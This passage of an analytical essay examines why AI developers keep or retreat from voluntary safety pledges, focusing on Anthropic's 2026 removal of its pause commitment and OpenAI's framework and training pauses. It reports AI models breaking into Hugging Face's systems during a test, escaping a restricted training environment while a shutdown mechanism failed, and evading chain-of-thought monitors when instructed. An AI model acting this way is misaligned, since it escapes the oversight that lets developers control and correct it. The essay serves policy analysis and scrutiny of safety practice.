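With more than two firms, the pressure from rivals can add up. Suppose a firm loses L to each rival that breaks the limit. With n firms, it keeps the limit only if b is at least c + (n − 1)L. If b = 3, c = 2 and L = 0.5, firms keep the limit when there are two or three of them, but not when there are four. The pressure would grow more slowly if rivals divided the same lost customers among themselves.

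The firms in the table are also equally strong, whereas in a real race one is usually ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may slow down and let its rival catch up if safety research is close behind, but it races to keep its advantage if safety is far behind. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the rivals can keep to such a bargain depends partly on the size of the gap between them.

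Damage to a firm's reputation could serve as the missing penalty. If customers, staff or investors imposed a penalty of more than 1 for a broken promise, both firms in the table would keep the limit without a regulator. Jiang and colleagues' findings on missed climate targets give little reason to rely on such a penalty.

The model also assumes that both firms know b. In practice, they have to guess how dangerous a new AI model is. If one firm estimates b at 3 and the other at 1, the second breaks the limit first, even if race pressure is zero. The more cautious firm then faces a rival that is already moving faster. A company under pressure also has a reason to lower its own estimate of the danger, because a lower estimate makes breaking the limit look responsible.

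Finally, c can grow with the business. For example, a promise to match electricity use with clean power every hour costs more as a company uses more electricity. If c rises from 2 to 4 while b stays at 3, the company breaks its limit even without a rival. Growth alone could therefore explain some of the retreat from climate pledges.

### How companies retreat from a limit

Real companies, unlike the firms in the table, can rewrite their limits. When a limit becomes harder to keep, a company usually changes the metric or the date first, then softens the wording, and finally restates the limit as a hope or as advice to the whole industry.

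A developer might promise twelve weeks of outside testing before each release while its rival releases a new model every eight weeks. The developer may start by counting its internal tests towards the twelve weeks, then promise outside testing only "where practicable", and eventually say that the industry should agree on a common testing period. Each change is small enough to defend, and critics can't identify when the company broke its promise.

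This order makes sense for a company that wants to reduce the cost of a pledge but keep the credit for making it, because people are less likely to notice a new metric than an open withdrawal. The climate record fits the pattern only loosely. Meta put its dates under review, Google softened its wording but kept its date, and Microsoft made one of its metrics stricter. The record also doesn't show that one company's retreat caused the next, as the ratchet effect would predict, because all four companies faced rising costs and the same political changes at about the same time.

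The last step is the hardest to judge. Advice to the whole industry places no burden on a company until others accept it, so giving it is a convenient way for the company to avoid limiting itself. The advice may also be correct, because a rule that binds every firm removes L. Anthropic made a collective-action argument of this kind when it dropped its pause commitment. One test of such an argument is whether the company supports a specific, enforceable rule when a government proposes one.

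### When a limit survives

Some limits survive rivalry because they cost little. Annual matching of electricity use is the clearest case among the climate pledges.

Customers can also give a firm a reason to keep its limit. If banks and hospitals prefer a model that has passed long safety tests, the careful firm gains business from its faster rival and L becomes negative. With c = 2 and L = −1, a firm would keep the limit even if b were only 1. This works only if customers can tell which firm is more careful and are willing to wait for its product.

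Other limits protect the firm itself. A developer that guards its models against theft keeps rivals from getting them, so it has a reason to spend money on security even if its rivals don't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can also change the outcome of a race. Liability works like the penalty in the two-firm model if a firm expects to pay for the harm it causes. It works less well against a catastrophe so large that the firm couldn't pay.

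As with annual matching, the fact that a company keeps this kind of limit is weak evidence of how it would treat a more expensive one. A pause commitment is the hardest kind to keep, because the company may lose customers to a rival's newer model, and its rivals also benefit if the pause prevents an accident.

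## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the promise to stop training or deploying models whenever its safeguards were not ready. It named competition as a main reason. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer withdrawing an expensive safety limit. Anthropic has published every version of the policy, so readers can compare its promises.

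### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its models at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

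Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try, and fail, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic committed to pause if these safeguards were not ready.

To avoid crossing a level by accident, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that fell just short at 99 units would be tested again by 396, well below 600.

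Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. It said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, but ordinary competition did not qualify. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote on when it might move a model to a lower safety level, it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, because that could start a race to the bottom.

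Outsiders had good reason to treat the pause as central. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Staff had reason to take the pause seriously too, because in later versions of the policy Anthropic promised to prepare them for possible pauses.

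### How the promise changed before 2026

Anthropic kept the pause in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) but made it less likely. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve a quicker substitute for a missing safeguard if it gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic wrote that it should therefore "rarely" need stronger restrictions, such as withdrawing or deleting a model.

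The second version also widened the escape clause. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse. Now it could lower its required safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

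Several smaller changes also loosened Anthropic's commitments. In 2024 it extended the interval between routine tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin, which it said the science of testing could not yet support. It also admitted then that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

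Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are convincing. It argued, for example, that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, a danger that insider theft would hardly affect. In 2024 it also made one rule stricter, saying it would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. But the sequence of changes, from adjusted measurements to advice for the whole industry, resembles the usual retreat from a limit.

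The commitment to pause remained in Anthropic's policy until the February 2026 rewrite. In version 2.2, which applied until then, Anthropic promised to stop training any model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides safety measures into those the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

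| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause training or withdraw the model | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Security against theft by states, for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic expected to require it of itself | Recommendation to the industry |
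| Rivals' behaviour | Could justify weaker safeguards | Can trigger a delay in two cases |
| A rival's better safeguard | No duty to match it | "Significant effort" to match it if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily a delay |
| Plans for new safeguards | No regular public plan | Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public but non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months |
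| Outside review | Advice from outside experts | Compulsory if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information |

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its lead. Under the second, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

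In the two-firm model, a company loses least by keeping a limit in these cases. A company with a long lead loses few customers by waiting, and a company whose rivals are all careful has no reckless rival to take its customers. Anthropic promises no delay in the remaining case, a close race against at least one careless competitor, where the pressure to race is greatest.

The second promise is also hard to trigger. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models and, for each one, an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that the competitor is careful. If the chances are independent, Anthropic has only a 41% chance of getting that evidence for all four. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies and will have to use its judgment.

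### Anthropic's reasons

When it published the new version, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had partly worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company had built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It had done this alone and at reasonable cost, and other developers had followed with similar policies. Anthropic expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet, for four reasons.

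One reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

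This explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the policy already told the company to assume, in doubtful cases, that the model had crossed the threshold. Under that rule, ambiguity makes the policy more demanding, since the company has to act earlier. Anthropic may have been close to having to act. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not.

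Anthropic also blamed slow government action. It had hoped governments would help put the hardest safeguards in place by the time models needed them, but federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. That description is fair, even though California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Government inaction made Anthropic's 2023 promise harder to keep. But the promise was not conditional on government help, so critics can reply that the company took that risk when it made the promise.

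Anthropic's third reason was that a company could not build some safeguards alone. It cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, that grades security from SL1 to SL5. RAND said SL5, which aims to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible", and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. This is a good argument against promising SL5, but Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 for AI that greatly accelerates research. Anthropic had also promised to pause precisely when a safeguard was missing.

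The last and most important reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic feels this pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's October 2026 prospectus, concludes that Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. A prospectus is more believable than a press statement on this point because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. But Anthropic also had a reason to persuade investors that it would keep up.

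A pause could hurt Anthropic without making the world less safe. The effect on safety depends on how rivals would respond, and the race models differ in their predictions of this. It also depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which any developer can believe about itself. If three developers all refuse to pause because each thinks the other two are more reckless, all three face the danger that a joint pause would have avoided.

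Anthropic could also have dealt with reckless rivals without dropping its commitment to pause, because the 2024 escape clause already covered them. Under that clause, Anthropic would pause unless it could point to a dangerous competitor, whereas under version 3.0 it continues unless it has good evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. The change therefore matters most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, as is usually the case in AI.

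Version 3.0 keeps one check on this reasoning. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report, and both its board and the trust that represents its public mission must approve the report.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The case against Anthropic rests largely on its own statements. It wrote in 2023 that it would "commit to pause", promised to arrange its finances accordingly, and presented the pause to a government as the policy's most notable feature. People have a reasonable complaint if they chose to work for Anthropic, or to trust it more than its rivals, partly because of that promise.

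Anthropic was entitled to change its policy, but it had given people little reason to expect this kind of change. In its defence, the company says it always called the policy a living document. The first version set out how the company could amend it, but Anthropic also wrote there that it expected most updates to be "incremental", and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. There was no such emergency in February 2026. Anthropic's public log of changes also records no case in which it kept training a model after the policy required a pause.

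In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though both rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

GovAI's argument is convincing if Anthropic would not have paused. A promise that a company secretly expects to break can do harm, because it may persuade governments that they don't need to act. A strict rule can also distort a company's judgment, because if crossing a threshold means stopping a training run worth billions of dollars, the people who interpret the tests are under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. But if Anthropic would have kept its word, even for a few months, the public lost a real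 safeguard. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have, because Anthropic dropped the commitment before having to decide whether to pause.

Anthropic rejected a more convenient option, which was to keep the commitment to pause but define the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice, and Anthropic could still have advertised its commitment.

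### The later versions of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The most important changes concern the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Anthropic set this threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 2 April, gives two ways to meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI to progress at twice the rate it would without significant help from AI, and automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

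Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, made the second route harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without AI's help. Suppose AI would currently improve by 10 points a year if only people worked on it, but once improved by 15 that way. The April wording would require 20 points a year, while the July wording would require 30. Continued progress must also be "likely" to bring more acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

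Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might stay steady instead of accelerating. That distinction is sensible, but Anthropic drew it when it was already close to the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week later, had already crossed the threshold.

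In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. Now it must be able to stand in for a specialist whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred leading ones. A model could help a team a great deal without replacing a specialist, so the new threshold appears higher, although Anthropic says it matches the danger better.

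Other changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public version. But Anthropic reduced its employees' access to the full report. It used to promise the report to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

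Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. The goal was for the system to match or outperform everyone who takes part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. This suggests that non-binding public goals can speed up safety work. It is weaker evidence about restraint that would put a company at a disadvantage, because Anthropic chose a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching, judged the result itself, and did not have to hold back a model to reach it.

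### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner's 2026 newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

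It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark results show how fast research was going when a company built its latest models, and a company that waits for them may act months too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. He also found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

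Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than its bug-bounty participants can
- publish its progress in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews

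Before November, Anthropic had started some of this work and finished the fourth item. It did not have to stop training. The demanding standards are recommendations to the industry. They include a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe.

Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay clearly applied. One required clear evidence that no competitor was close, and the other required strong evidence that all the relevant competitors were careful. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", which makes it hard to show that no competitor was close. He also announced that the company would delay its next big training run by at least six weeks, which its policy allowed but did not require.

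The 2024 policy would have been much more demanding. Anthropic then expected that AI able to accelerate research dramatically would need protection against theft by states, along with a strong case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. If a model crossed the threshold before the required security was ready, Anthropic would have had to use an equally effective substitute or stop training comparable models. This rule would have given the company a deadline, though it might not have forced a pause on 10 November itself, because it applied to models that had crossed the threshold and Anthropic was relying partly on models it had not yet built.

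When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still in force.

### How this retreat differs from the climate ones

Anthropic was more open about its retreat than the technology companies were about theirs. Google played down its net-zero target without announcing the change, and Microsoft's talks about its hourly goal leaked. Anthropic published the new text, the old text and its reasons on the same day. The introduction to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company had changed its thresholds since the previous report. Of the technology companies, Meta came closest to this openness when it publicly reviewed its dates.

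The timing differs too. Google, Microsoft and Meta kept their targets while their emissions rose, so the public can see how far they have fallen short. Anthropic removed its promise before the most demanding part applied, so it avoided breaking the promise but left no record of what it would have done under pressure. The climate equivalent would be a company withdrawing its 2030 target in 2022, before most of its AI data centres existed, and saying it expected competitors to power theirs with gas.

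Anthropic replaced the pause with disclosure, which restrains a company only if somebody reacts to what it discloses. Jiang and colleagues found that few people reacted when companies missed their 2020 climate targets. Anthropic's disclosures are also harder to use than an emissions total. Anyone can compare Google's yearly emissions with its target, but a Risk Report has no such number, and its public version may omit important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

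## How have other AI safety pledges fared?

AI developers have kept many of their promises to test models and publish information about them, but their promises to pause have fared worse. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and outside reviewers say OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed its next large model.

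### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

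*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The four companies with climate pledges all scored above average, from 67% for Amazon and Meta to 77% for Google.

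Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. No company met all three indicators, which were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers gave a point only if they found a public document from the company showing that it had met the indicator, and they ignored leaks and news reports. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that kept the details secret to guard against theft would score the same as a company with no security.

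Companies also averaged a low 34% on helping outsiders report flaws, mainly by paying bounties, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is less likely to explain this score, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. A company that has published nothing about a bounty probably doesn't offer one.

Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of those got full points because they had nothing to mark. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do. These reports are also good advertising, so companies have commercial reasons to keep this promise, as they do with annual matching of electricity use.

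Vague wording made other promises hard to judge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Two researchers scored the companies independently and agreed on only 76% of their 480 initial decisions.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its existing practices matched the commitments better. The commitments were a weak test of restraint, because a company could satisfy all 30 indicators without ever holding back a model.

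### Seoul and the promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised more by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

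Publishing a framework required little new work from some of the companies. OpenAI had published one in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, and pointed to it in its progress report for the Paris summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). xAI started later and had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

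Each company set the terms for holding back a model in its own policy. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level. Google DeepMind's first policy, from May 2024, was looser. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company could pause development or deployment, or add other protections instead.

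By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or eliminated a commitment to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The conclusion appeared in the institute's AI Safety Index, for which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

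The institute has long argued for drastic action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so low grades from them are unsurprising. Readers can check their claim about pause commitments more easily than a grade, by comparing a company's old policy with its new one. Anthropic's policies clearly support the claim, but OpenAI's support it less clearly because its 2025 policy still contains a promise to halt.

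The grades are a poor measure of whether a company kept its word. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, even though the reviewers criticised it in the same edition for weakening its pause commitment. xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade, but it was not among the four companies that the reviewers said had weakened their pause commitments. A company with a weak policy can get a very low grade without having weakened any commitment.

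Mistral, a French developer that also failed, objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, and argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it is irrelevant to whether the four larger companies changed their promises.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical poses a new kind of danger, such as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must "halt further development"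 until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The word "specified" weakens this promise because the halt could end once OpenAI finishes writing the standard, even if engineers need another three months to build everything in it. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would develop a model further only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to High or below. The 2025 version still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI can't write a standard and ignore it. But its leaders decide what is sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a committee of the board.

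Like Anthropic's 2024 policy, OpenAI's has an escape clause tied to rivals' conduct. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

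These conditions prevent a complete race to the bottom, but they still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's scored 8 when a rival released an equally dangerous model whose safeguards scored 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue, as Anthropic did in 2024, that its own model added little risk. The least careful developer would then largely determine how careful OpenAI had to be.

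When OpenAI first developed a model that reached the Critical threshold, in the summer of 2026, it tightened its safeguards rather than invoking this clause.

OpenAI did, however, start rewriting the framework. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that a model called Astra might already have reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also connects the rewrite to Astra. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

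OpenAI says it will extend the framework to cover the safeguards it now applies throughout training, which the 2025 text describes only briefly. The new version could turn out stricter, though rewriting a limit just as the company reaches it invites suspicion. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether it is stricter until they can compare the two versions and, in particular, check whether the new one still includes the promise to halt.

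Who applies the rules also matters. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's legal duties are separate from its voluntary promises. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets requirements such as those of the European Union's AI Act, and says that the Preparedness Framework will continue to define OpenAI's own approach. OpenAI can therefore loosen its promises without necessarily changing how it complies with the law.

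### OpenAI's pauses

The first pause followed a security breach in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restarted the work gradually, as each part met new security rules.

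On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, which was not involved in the breach, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions.

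The holds were brief. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also trained the model to resist misuse. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI had other safeguards for requests the model did not refuse. In another test, based on the Hugging Face breach, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

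Some of OpenAI's evidence was concerning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result, but it decided for itself that the remaining safeguards were good enough. The framework allows this, and no outside body had to approve the release.

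OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. A single two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year's training time, but monitoring is a continuing expense, so it may be better evidence that the company will pay for safety. OpenAI also has its own reasons to pay, because another break-in by one of its models could damage its reputation and business.

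OpenAI's August announcement also included a specific rule for pausing work. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this is easier to follow than a general promise to pause because it sets a deadline and usually stops only one piece of work.

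A month later, OpenAI had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A research model had gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a mechanism for shutting the model down also failed. By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

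During this second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star". Google described its climate targets in similar terms, but OpenAI did introduce safety cases by November.

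### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November, its CEO, Amodei, announced a training delay in an essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

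The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the new model will benefit from those improvements when training starts.

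If Anthropic has a three-month lead over a rival, a six-week setback would erase almost half of it, while a three-day setback would erase about 3%. Lifland's estimate concerns dangerous capabilities, not sales or market position, so the commercial harm could be greater than 3% suggests, though continued research should also reduce that harm.

Lifland has a reason to consider the delay inadequate, since the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. Still, the group doesn't dismiss Anthropic's stated plan to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Because the wait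 applies to every model, it can slow progress more than a longer one-time delay.

A delay can also reduce risk without slowing progress much. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the benefit will last after training resumes. The company's report on the finished safeguards will make it clearer whether it has succeeded. Amodei says Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause costs the company more directly, because it can't sell those models widely in the meantime.

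Anthropic has kept at least one recent promise quickly. In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the evaluators had started work by the end of November. However, the promise did not oblige Anthropic to stop if the evaluators found something worrying.

Amodei argues that such voluntary steps spread. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but it works best for practices that rivals can adopt without falling behind. A rival may win back some candidates by copying an outside-evaluation programme, while copying a long pause would also delay its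 work.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Unlike the company's old pause commitment, this promise has no threshold or test, so outsiders could not show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Were the pauses required, or only affordable?

A limit binds a company if it makes the company do something to its own disadvantage that it would not otherwise have done. A pause is better evidence that a limit binds if the company published the limit beforehand and had little choice about applying it.

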